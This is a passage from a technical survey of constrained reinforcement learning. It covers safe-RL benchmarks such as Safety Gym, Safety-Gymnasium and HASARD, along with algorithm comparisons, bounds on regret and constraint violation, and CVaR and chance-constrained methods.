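Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO without constraints, their Lagrangian versions, and CPO. They divided every score by unconstrained PPO's score in the same environment. The table gives the averages over all 18 environments. "Excess" is the amount by which the final cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
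| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% of PPO's excess, while CPO removed only about 41%. CPO did worst with Doggo, where its excess was 1.07 times PPO's. With Point and Car the ratio was about 0.36, still far above that of either Lagrangian method. The result is more credible because Achiam had also led the work on CPO and had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

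Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors in CPO's updates, and infer that these environments are harder than those in the original CPO experiments. They did not test this explanation directly. They also left out the cost shaping that gave CPO a safety margin in the 2017 experiments, where it slightly exceeded its limit without shaping. This omission may account for some of the difference.

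The Lagrangian methods also make approximation errors, but they are less sensitive to a persistent error because of how they set λ. Suppose every update raises the true cost by 5 more than the surrogate predicts. When CPO is 5 over the limit, it chooses a step predicted to reduce the cost by 5, but the true cost does not change, so CPO can remain 5 over indefinitely. A Lagrangian method keeps raising λ while the measured cost is over the limit, so its excess cannot persist in this way.

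The Lagrangian methods met the limit partly by doing much less of the task. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of it. Unconstrained PPO had learned to walk and do the task, so the failure came from combining locomotion with the constraint. On level 2 environments with all three robots, the two methods earned 13% and 15% of PPO's reward.

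### Safety-Gymnasium and the effect of code

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. However, Safety Gym depended on an interface to its physics simulator that received no updates after 2021. Several successors followed, including *GUARD* (2023), which combines Safety Gym with existing code libraries to give algorithms a common platform.

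In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the environments on the current simulator and added more robots, camera input, multi-agent tasks, and walking robots with a speed limit. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. To check it, they ran four of the algorithms in both SafePO and older code, with a cost limit of 25 and at least three training runs. Some results differed greatly between the two. The table gives reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's reward, then cost as a multiple of the limit.

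| Algorithm and task | SafePO | Other code |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, Point robot, goal | 0.78, 1.10 | 0.81, 1.99 and 0.28, 2.05 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, humanoid with speed limit | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, humanoid with speed limit | 0.72, 2.38 | 0.05, 0.01 and 0.71, 0.79 |
| FOCOPS, Car robot, button | 0.04, 1.21 | 0.53, 6.02 |

PPO-Lagrangian earned ten times as much reward on the humanoid with SafePO's implementation as with the code released with Safety Gym. This makes it more likely that the implementation also caused its weak result in the FOCOPS paper.

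Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained algorithms within SafePO on 20 navigation tasks and 6 speed-limited tasks. The next table gives the number of tasks on which each algorithm's average cost was within the limit, and its median reward, again relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within limit (of 20) | Median navigation reward | Speed-limited tasks within limit (of 6) |
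|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.26 | 5 |
| CUP | 11 | 0.25 | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 9 | 0.12 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0.25 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.66 | 4 |
| CPO | 8 | 0.57 | 6 |
| RCPO | 7 | 0.55 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0.30 | 5 |

On the navigation tasks, the algorithms with the highest median rewards exceeded the limit more often than not, so these results do not show which algorithm is best. They also only partly support the 2019 finding, because PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit more often than CPO but TRPO-Lagrangian did not. The algorithms differed much less on the six speed-limited tasks. Ji and colleagues write that every algorithm stayed within the limit on those tasks. That is true of each algorithm's average, but TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit.

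During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the limit than CPO's, and adding PID control reduced the time it spent far above the limit. This agrees with the original argument for PID control, although the final policies trained with PID control stayed within the limit on fewer navigation tasks.

### OmniSafe and agreement between papers

OmniSafe, another 2023 library by many of the same people, has become a common base for newer comparisons. The twelve-algorithm study in *CSPO* used it, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used it for tests on speed-limited robots. Both used a limit of 25 and five training runs, so readers can check whether different groups get similar results with the same code.

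*CSPO* and Yu and colleagues' study report similar results for PPO-Lagrangian in several cases. On Ant, its reward was 3,134 in *CSPO* and 3,206 in Yu and colleagues' study, with costs of 24.3 and 22.5. On Swimmer, its reward was within one point of 64 and its cost was over the limit in both studies. These results agree much more closely than those compared between papers in the previous section. On Hopper, however, its reward was 607 in one study and 962 in the other, and varied widely between training runs in both.

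Yu and colleagues' method, SDLA, computes a new multiplier from each batch with a one-dimensional search, giving more weight to runs with a high penalised reward. It can start to penalise cost before the average cost reaches the limit. If every run had the same cost, the penalty would start at half the limit. Among the PPO-based methods that kept to the limit, SDLA had the highest average reward on four of the five robots. On the fifth, Ant, it was 6 points behind PPO-Lagrangian.

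The navigation tasks are still difficult in 2026. In *CSPO*'s comparison, the best reward within the limit for the Car robot on the button task was 0.70, while the Point robot reached 10.15 on its version of the task.

### HASARD: learning from images

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, criticise Safety-Gymnasium's camera tasks for amounting to two-dimensional navigation around obstacles that stand still or follow fixed paths. Their benchmark uses the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, so it has to judge distance, remember what is out of view and anticipate movement.

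HASARD has six tasks at three levels of difficulty. In Precipice Plunge, for example, the agent earns reward for descending a cave and incurs a cost for damage from falls. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at distant moving targets and has to avoid hitting neutral characters nearby. In Armament Burden, it collects weapons, and carrying too many incurs a cost and slows it down. The cost budget is 5 per episode for three of the tasks and 50 for the other three.

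Part of the difficulty comes from the images. When Tomilin and colleagues coloured each type of object uniformly in one task, reward rose by 21%, and adding exact distances in another raised it by 34%. Training in stages also helped. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, an agent that trained on the easier levels first earned a reward of 18.8, compared with 6.7 for one that spent the same total number of steps on the hardest level.

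Tomilin and colleagues trained six algorithms for 500 million steps each and judged PID control the most effective overall. A fixed penalty gave erratic results. On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, it achieved a reward of 238 at a cost of 0.7, while PID control achieved 232 at a cost of 44. On the middle level of Remedy Rush, the fixed penalty achieved almost no reward, compared with 33 for PID control.

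Yu and colleagues later tested SDLA on HASARD. SDLA's average cost was within budget in all 18 combinations of task and level, and each time it had the highest reward among the compared methods that stayed within budget. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, its reward was 19.5, twice that of unconstrained PPO. A constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so PPO must have learned a poor policy there, perhaps because the agent kept overloading itself. PPO's score is therefore not a true upper bound on reward, although Tomilin and colleagues treat it as one.

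SDLA earned more than a human player in 6 of the 18 combinations, but on the hardest level the human was ahead in five of the six tasks. The human figures are averages over only ten episodes. The comparison between algorithms also has weaknesses, because Yu and colleagues trained their own method five times but took the baseline results from archived runs, with three runs per baseline in their learning curves.

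### One limit, an average and a few runs

Ray and colleagues left the cost limit out of Safety Gym's environments because they thought the system's designer should choose it. But their own value of 25 has become the usual limit, even for speed-limited robots whose costs measure something else. An algorithm's rank at 25 may not hold at another limit, as Spoor and colleagues argued from their sweep of multipliers. *CSPO* varies the limit for its own method on one task, and Tomilin and colleagues vary it for PPO-Lagrangian on their easiest level, but neither experiment shows whether the ranking of algorithms would change.

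A strict pass-or-fail test at the cost limit can also give odd rankings. On HASARD, PID control's average cost was over the budget in 9 of the 18 combinations, but never by more than 5%. On the middle level of Remedy Rush, its cost was 5.15 against a budget of 5, so under Safety Gym's rule it ranks below the fixed-penalty agent, which stays within budget by doing almost nothing. Reporting how far each algorithm exceeds the limit, as Ray and colleagues also did, gives a fairer picture.

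Because the limit applies to an average, the standard scores can also hide bad episodes. A Safety Gym robot that is safe for 39 episodes and in unsafe contact for all 1,000 steps of the 40th has an average cost of 25 per episode, the same as a robot that is in unsafe contact for 25 steps of every episode.

Many differences are also uncertain because each task has only three to five training runs. Yu and colleagues report an average reward of 116 for SDLA on Swimmer, with a standard deviation of 58 across five runs, so the standard error is about 26. Tuning adds to the uncertainty. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their scores may not be the best each class can achieve. *CSPO* used different settings of its main parameter for navigation and locomotion. These choices are reasonable, but a developer naturally spends more effort on a new method than on the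 baselines.

### Costs during training

OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints while they are still learning. It gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The algorithms tested so far are far from this goal. Even if an agent's training episodes averaged exactly the limit, 10 million steps would include 250,000 unsafe ones, and Doggo's 100 million would include 2.5 million.

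Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard algorithms that discard old data and learn no model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They chose the cost rate as a measure because it counts every such event, but they concede that it can hide instability, because a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare only the final policy's return and cost. Such comparisons can miss violations during training. In Yu and colleagues' results, PPO-Lagrangian's final average cost on Ant was within the limit, but the agent had exceeded the limit in 38.7% of the logged training updates, compared with 6.7% for SDLA. *CSPO* also reports how often each algorithm exceeds its limit, but it excludes the first 30% of training, so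 agents have already had time to learn the most obvious hazards when counting begins.

### A cost signal supplied in advance

In all these benchmarks, the agent receives its exact cost after every step. Safety Gym's lidar also has a separate channel for each kind of dangerous object. A real robot would need a separate system to recognise harm, and that system could be wrong. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may transfer poorly to real safety-critical applications, and Tomilin and colleagues say that behaviour learned in Doom would need significant adaptation.

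Ray and colleagues discuss a more general criticism, that a designer can specify the cost wrongly just as easily as the reward. Constraints would then only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. For example, Safety Gym's level 1 Goal environments include a vase, but the agent incurs no cost for hitting it, so an agent that hits the vase in every episode can still get a perfect safety score.

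Ray and colleagues reply that a system can learn costs, like rewards, from human judgements. They also conjecture that costs would carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. The argument is plausible, but Safety Gym's standard scores cannot test it because they are calculated on the assumption that the given cost is correct. Ray and colleagues suggest using the environments to study agents that must infer the safety requirements, which would test the argument more directly.

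## What can be guaranteed while the policy is still learning

An agent that doesn't know the transitions or the costs may have to exceed its budget to learn which policies stay within it. If the states and actions are few enough to list, some algorithms ensure that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Others, with high probability, never run an infeasible policy, but they need a safe policy to start from. These guarantees are proved for small or highly structured problems and do not cover the neural networks in the benchmarks, although some of the same difficulties arise there.

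### Counting violations

Most of this theory uses K episodes of H steps each, without discounting. J_r and J_c are then expected totals over one episode, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The agent chooses a policy πₖ before episode k, and the policy may depend on the time step. If π* is the best feasible policy, the *regret* is the reward lost by learning instead of following π* from the start:

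Regret(K) = Σₖ [ J_r(π*) − J_r(πₖ) ].

There are two ways to add up violations:

signed violation = Σₖ [ J_c(πₖ) − d ]

positive violation = Σₖ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d).

Suppose the budget is 1 and the policies in four episodes have expected costs of 2, 0, 2 and 0. The signed terms, cost minus budget, are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which add up to zero. The positive parts add up to 2. If the pattern continues for 1,000 episodes, the signed total is still zero even though half of the policies were infeasible, and the positive total is 500.

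In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the two measures soft and hard violation, and their soft version counts a negative total as zero. Soft violation is a poor measure of collisions because it lets careful driving offset an earlier crash.

Regret can cancel in the same way, because an infeasible policy may collect more reward than π*. Its regret term is then negative and offsets losses in other episodes.

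A typical guarantee bounds these totals by a multiple of √K. The bound on the average per episode then shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

### Optimistic exploration

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analysed two approaches. The first, OptCMDP, counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each step, and estimates the rewards, costs and transitions from averages. After n tries of an action in a given state and step, the uncertainty about its cost is roughly 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Before each episode, the algorithm solves the constrained problem assuming the lowest costs, the highest rewards and the most favourable transitions consistent with the data.

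This is still a linear program, but the transition probabilities are now variables too. The occupancy measure therefore needs an entry for each state, action and next state, which multiplies its size by the number of states. Efroni and colleagues also give a version that needs less computation, which keeps the estimated transitions and subtracts a larger bonus from the costs. Its linear program is the ordinary size, but its bound for the early episodes is worse.

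If the true values lie within the estimated ranges, π* always satisfies the constraints under the optimistic estimates, so the algorithm never rules it out. If the chosen policy's constraint cost is higher than predicted, the policy must have used actions the agent had little data on, and running it supplies more data on them. Over n uses of an action, the errors add up to about 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n, or roughly 2√n, which is why the bounds contain √K.

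With high probability, the positive parts of the regret and of the violation are each at most about

√(S N A H⁴ K),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The expression leaves out constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with K. Efroni and colleagues' printed bounds also lack the factor A. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out the omission and believe it is a typo.

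The second approach replaces the linear program with a multiplier. In its primal-dual version, each episode reweights the action probabilities exponentially, using optimistic estimates of reward and penalised cost, and then moves each multiplier by a gradient step. This takes much less computation. With I constraints, the bounds are about

√(S N A H⁴ K) + (1 + Iρ) √(H⁴ K) for the regret, and

(1 + 1/ρ) √(I S N A H⁴ K) + I √(H⁴ K) for the violation.

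Here ρ is the upper bound on the multiplier from Slater's condition. The algorithm needs ρ, or a larger number, as an input.

These bounds apply only to the signed totals, and Efroni and colleagues do not think a better analysis of the same updates would extend them to positive violations. The two-state example supports their view. Over each cycle of the ordinary multiplier updates, the signed violation is zero but the positive violation is 0.5, so the total positive violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

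Later multiplier methods bound the positive parts. Zhou and colleagues list two for linear models, where known features of each state and action determine the transitions. Both keep the positive violation to a multiple of √K without knowing a safe action in advance. Zhou and colleagues' own method for hard violation searches for a suitable multiplier in each episode and checks the resulting policy against a cautious estimate of the constraint, instead of updating λ gradually from one episode to the next. These bounds still allow violations, especially early in training.

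### A safe baseline and pessimistic costs

To avoid violating the constraint while it learns, the agent has to assume that an unfamiliar action has a high cost. Suppose the delivery robot knows how often each policy reaches each state but not the average cost of a low-battery delivery. The true average is 0.2 and the budget is 0.5. The table compares an optimistic robot, which uses the lowest cost consistent with the data, with a pessimistic one, which uses the highest. Each makes as many low-battery deliveries as it can without exceeding the budget under its own estimate, up to the bold policy's 6.16.

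| Range of possible costs per delivery | Optimistic robot: deliveries, true J_c | Pessimistic robot: deliveries, true J_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no data) | 6.16, 1.23 | 0.50, 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 (about 100 tries) | 5.00, 1.00 | 1.67, 0.33 |
| 0.19 to 0.21 (about 10,000 tries) | 2.63, 0.53 | 2.38, 0.48 |

Both robots approach the correct figure of 2.5 deliveries. The optimistic robot approaches it from above and exceeds the budget throughout, while the pessimistic one stays within the budget but gives up reward. The pessimistic robot can start learning only because it already has a feasible policy, which is to recharge whenever the battery is low. Starting from that policy, it can add an occasional risky delivery and stay within the budget even assuming the worst possible cost.

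Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, turn this into an algorithm for unknown rewards, costs and transitions. The agent must have a *safe baseline*, a policy whose expected cost d_b is known and below the budget d. DOPE then works in two phases:

1. For the first K₀ episodes, the agent follows the baseline and collects data.
2. After that, it solves a linear program before each episode, with the uncertainty added to the costs.

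The first phase is necessary because, with little data, even the baseline fails the pessimistic test. The length of this phase is about S²AH⁴/(d − d_b)², again up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Pessimism alone makes the agent avoid whatever it has not tried. DOPE counteracts this by assuming favourable transitions and adding a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions. The bonus is larger when the baseline policy's expected cost is close to the limit. Assuming favourable transitions could lead DOPE to underestimate a policy's cost, so the penalty added to the costs is large enough to cover that error as well.

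Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the budget and the regret is at most about

S H³ √(A K) / (d − d_b).

The experiments with DOPE used very small problems and averaged 20 runs. In one problem, a device streams media from a base station and has to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast connection in at most half of its ten steps on average. The baseline policy used a fifth of this budget. DOPE never violated the constraint, whereas OptCMDP violated it by a large margin but reached low regret sooner. OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm with pessimistic costs, was also safe but kept choosing the baseline for so long that it had learned little by the end. A less cautious baseline lowered DOPE's regret only moderately.

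The first phase can be long even for small problems. The streaming problem has 21 states, two actions, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, so the formula for K₀ gives about 550,000 episodes. For a three-state problem in the same experiments, it gives about 4,000.

Any algorithm that must be safe from the start needs a baseline, because an agent with no information about its environment cannot identify a safe first policy. In practice, the baseline might be an existing controller or a policy that does very little, but someone has to establish its expected cost by other means.

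### How much data a nearly optimal policy needs

If the agent trains in a simulator, constraint violations during training may not matter, but it still matters how many samples the agent needs to return a good policy. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) distinguishes two goals, both of which allow the policy's reward to fall short of the best feasible reward by a small amount ε. *Relaxed feasibility* also allows the policy's cost to exceed the budget slightly, while *strict feasibility* requires it to stay within the budget.

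Strict feasibility is harder because the agent has only estimates of the cost. To be sure of meeting the budget d, it has to plan with a tighter one, d − Δ, where Δ covers the estimation error. How much reward the agent loses by doing so depends on *Slater's margin* ζ, the difference between the budget d and the lowest expected cost of any policy. In the delivery robot example, ζ is 0.5.

One way to meet the tighter budget is to follow the lowest-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best feasible policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most

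(1 − Δ/ζ) d + (Δ/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − Δ.

An episode's reward is at most H, so the mixture loses at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss within ε, Δ can be at most εζ/H, and the agent must estimate costs to within that error. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so strict feasibility needs about H²/ζ² times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. When ζ is small, tightening the budget slightly rules out most of the good policies. At ζ = 0 the argument gives no finite bound on the number of samples.

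A better algorithm cannot avoid this dependence. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied discounted problems with a *generative model*, a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action on request. Their algorithm achieves strict feasibility with about

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

samples, and they prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do substantially better. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds an upper bound with the same factor 1/(ε²ζ²) for long-run averages, also by tightening the constraint.

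Tightening the budget had already greatly reduced the number of samples needed for strict feasibility. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) reduced the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε², so halving ε takes 4 times as many samples instead of 32. However, their algorithm uses a generative model, which the earlier one did not need.

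### Online learning and learned features in 2026

A robot cannot jump to any state it wants to sample. It has to get there by acting. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that this restriction hardly raises the number of samples. Their algorithm needs about

SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility.

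The first figure matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems, so a constraint makes the problem essentially no harder if small violations are acceptable. The second matches the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, translated to episodes.

For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 4 million episodes for relaxed feasibility. For strict feasibility, they give 400 million if ζ is 1 and 40 billion if ζ is 0.1. Under the 2020 bound for OptCMDP, with N = 10, bringing the average violation down to 0.1 would take 400 million episodes, 100 times the newer figure for relaxed feasibility.

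The improvement comes partly from updating the estimated transitions only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. This limits how strongly the estimates and the chosen policies depend on each other, a dependence that had made earlier bounds loose.

The strict result guarantees zero violation only for the policy that the algorithm returns, not for those it runs while learning. Liu and colleagues measure violation during training by the signed total. The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies from training, and Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a single policy drawn from such a mixture may violate the constraint significantly. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, and the designer may not know its value. Liu and colleagues leave the extension to multiple constraints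 and function approximation to later work.

Zhou and colleagues address problems with too many states to list. In a *low-rank* model, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the inner product of two short feature vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. Their algorithm learns the features of each state and action, which earlier methods for linear models assumed the designer knew. Learning them requires trying actions at random, so the policy the algorithm executes in an episode differs from the one it computes.

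If the chance of a random action in episode k is k^(−p), the computed policies' regret and soft violation grow as K^(1/2 + p) over K episodes. This rate rises with p because a larger p means less random exploration and therefore worse features. Executing the random actions adds a term that grows as K^(1 − p). The two rates are equal at p = 1/4, where the executed policies' regret and soft violation grow as K^(3/4). For hard violation, the best balance gives K^(7/8). At that rate, ignoring constants, the average hard violation takes 100 million episodes to fall to a tenth of its initial scale.

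Zhou and colleagues state that none of this implies that each training episode is safe. Their proofs also assume that a finite list of candidate models includes the true one, and that the agent can sample from the states the current policy visits. The bounds do not include the costs the agent incurs while reaching those states.

### From tables to neural networks

Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds can be too large to be informative. Zhou and colleagues' bound for computed policies is proportional to the number of actions, the square of the number of features, 1/(1 − γ)² and √K. With 4 actions, 10 features and γ = 0.99, that is 4 million times √K. Their model scales costs so that the violation is at most 1 per episode, and therefore at most K in total, so the bound is uninformative until K exceeds 16 trillion. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual performance may be much better,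 but the theorems don't show that it will be.

OptCMDP and DOPE measure uncertainty by counting visits to each state and action, which doesn't work when a neural network learns from camera images. The agent rarely sees the same image twice, so its counts stay near zero. A pessimistic algorithm would then never leave its baseline, and an optimistic one would treat almost every policy as feasible. A network could estimate its own uncertainty, but the proofs need that estimate to cover the true error with high probability, and nobody has shown that it does for the networks in the benchmarks. Bura and colleagues leave function approximation to future work. Lu and colleagues prove convergence for policies stored as tables and for policies based on a linear score of fixed features, but for neural networks they report only experiments. CPO's bound on each update applies to networks in principle,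 but at ordinary settings it exceeds the largest possible cost.

The lower bounds are more relevant to neural networks. Small tabular problems are among those a network might face, so a general-purpose algorithm cannot avoid the dependence on ζ by using a network, although a particular task may be easier than the worst case. Without prior knowledge of the problem, the algorithm also cannot identify a safe first policy, whatever the network's architecture.

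Like the signed total, Safety Gym's cost rate can hide swings in cost during training, because policies with costs below the limit offset those with costs above it. The sum of the positive excesses would reveal these swings, but computing it requires an estimate of each policy's expected cost.

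## Constraints on rare and single-episode costs

Suppose one policy costs 1 in every episode, and another costs 100 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a budget of 1 allows both, even if a cost of 100 represents a wrecked robot. A designer who cares about this difference can limit how often high costs occur, the average cost of the worst episodes, the cost of every episode, or the danger in every state. These quantities are harder to estimate than expected cost, and limiting them usually reduces the reward. The strictest limits may leave no feasible policy.

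### Four limits on the same two policies

The total cost C of one episode is random, with mean J_c. A *chance constraint* requires P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε, so at most a fraction ε of episodes may have a cost above ℓ. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, and a CVaR constraint keeps it at or below ℓ. A per-episode limit requires C ≤ ℓ with probability 1. A per-state limit applies at every step, for example to the distance from the nearest obstacle.

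In the table, each episode has 100 steps and each policy spreads its cost evenly over them. The second policy therefore incurs a cost of 1 per step in its bad episodes.

| Requirement | Costs 1 every time | Costs 100 one time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 1, met | 1, met |
| At most 2% of episodes above 10 | 0%, met | 1%, met |
| Mean of the worst 5% at most 10 | 1, met | 20, not met |
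| No episode above 10 | 1, met | 100, not met |
| No step above 0.5 | 0.01, met | 1, not met |

The chance constraint admits the second policy because its bad episodes are rare enough, and would still admit it if each of them cost a million. CVaR also depends on how much those episodes cost. The worst 5% of episodes are the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so their mean cost, which is the CVaR, is 20.

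All of these quantities are hard to estimate when the cost is rare. A batch of 100 episodes under the second policy has a 37% chance of containing no bad episode. All the estimates are then zero, including the expected cost, but the stricter limits depend more on the few episodes in the tail.

### CVaR and the accumulated cost

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that turns CVaR into a minimisation:

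CVaR = min over ν of [ ν + E max(0, C − ν) / ε ].

For the second policy with ε = 0.05, setting ν = 0 gives 1/0.05 = 20, and setting ν = 10 gives 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28. The minimum is 20, as in the table. The ν that gives the minimum is the *value at risk*, the lowest cost exceeded in at most a fraction ε of episodes.

The algorithm can therefore learn ν together with the policy. After each batch of episodes it makes three updates:

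1. It raises ν if more than a share ε of the episodes cost more than ν, and lowers it if fewer do.
2. It changes the policy to earn more reward, with a penalty of λ(C − ν)/ε for each episode that costs more than ν.
3. It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above ℓ, and lowers it otherwise.

The step sizes are largest for ν and smallest for λ. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum, assuming that episodes have a maximum length and that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. With ε = 0.01, however, only about one episode in a hundred affects the penalty, and each such episode has a weight of 100. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) calls the direct policy update fragile in practice and builds the constraint into PPO instead.

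The linear program for expected costs does not carry over to CVaR, because the occupancy measure no longer determines whether a policy is feasible. In the two-state example, moving with probability 0.2 at every step and deciding once at the start have the same occupancy measure and expected cost of 0.25, but the mean cost in the worst quarter of runs is 0.8 for the first policy and 1 for the second. A policy that depends on the current state alone may therefore not be enough. Chow and colleagues cite a proof that some optimal policy needs only the state, the time and the cost accumulated so far, and their actor-critic algorithms add a running record of that cost to the state.

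*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to the cost of single steps, weighted by the occupancy measure, rather than to the total cost of an episode. Leaving discounting aside, a policy with one unsafe step in every 100-step episode has the same share of unsafe steps as a policy with 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred. The per-step CVaR is therefore the same for both policies, so, like an average, it doesn't distinguish costs spread across episodes from costs concentrated in a few.

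*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes CVaR as one of a larger family of *spectral* risk measures, which are weighted averages of all possible costs in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. Equal weights give the expected cost, while CVaR puts all the weight on the worst share of outcomes.

### A trust-region version

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, constrain CVaR with trust-region updates like those of CPO. Their method, also called TRC, assumes that the episode cost has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, so that

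CVaR = J_c + kσ,

where k depends only on ε. It is 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%.

CPO predicts J_c for a nearby policy from the current batch. TRC adds a second critic for the expected square of the total cost, predicts that square in the same way, and subtracts J_c² from it to get σ². The update then maximises predicted reward while keeping the predicted CVaR within the limit. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, TRC only reduces the predicted CVaR. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the true CVaR but, as in CPO, drop the bound's divergence term to avoid very small steps.

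Kim and Oh tested TRC on navigation tasks with several simulated robots and a wheeled robot called Jackal. They report that TRC performed 1.93 times as well as the baselines and satisfied the constraint in every experiment.

The Gaussian assumption is a weakness when disasters are rare. The second policy in the table has σ = 9.95. The formula gives 21.5 for its worst 5%, close to the true 20, but only 27.5 for its worst 1%, where the true figure is 100. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids the assumption by training networks to estimate the quantiles of the cost. It also reuses old data, which TRC cannot do, and checks the trained policy with reachability analysis, a method for per-state limits.

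### Chance constraints from a mean and a variance

The simplest way to impose a chance constraint is to assign a new cost of 1 to each episode whose original cost exceeds ℓ, and 0 to every other episode. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of a violation, so any algorithm for expected costs applies, including CPO. But as the policy becomes safer, violations become rarer, so the algorithm has less to learn from.

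Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality instead. For any distribution with mean J_c and variance σ², and any limit ℓ above the mean,

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − J_c)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − J_c)².

For ε = 0.02, the factor on the left is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. Under a Gaussian distribution, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough.

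The bound can be very loose. For the second policy and a limit of 10, it is 99/(99 + 81), or 55%, while the true probability is 1%. At a limit of 100, the bound is exactly 1%. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be lower in general, because some distribution always reaches this one. The Cantelli constraint implies the CVaR constraint with the same ε and ℓ, which in turn implies the chance constraint.

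Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, must express the expected square of the episode cost as a sum over steps. If y is the cost accumulated so far, a further cost c raises the square from y² to (y + c)², an increase of c² + 2yc. If the state includes y, this increase is an ordinary per-step cost, and a critic can learn its total. Canary then predicts the mean and expected square of the episode cost for nearby policies and updates the policy as CPO does. If it cannot satisfy the constraints within the trust region, it first brings the mean below the limit and then reduces the variance.

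The practical argument for Canary is that it learns from more episodes. Tangri and Calliess compare the relative variance of each estimate, which is its variance divided by the square of the true value. With N episodes, the relative variance scales as 1/(pN) for the charge of 1, where p is the probability of a violation, and as 1/(εN) for CVaR. For Cantelli it scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. A robot that drains its battery at every step has f = 1, so every episode contributes to the estimate. For the second policy in the table, f is 1%, and the advantage disappears.

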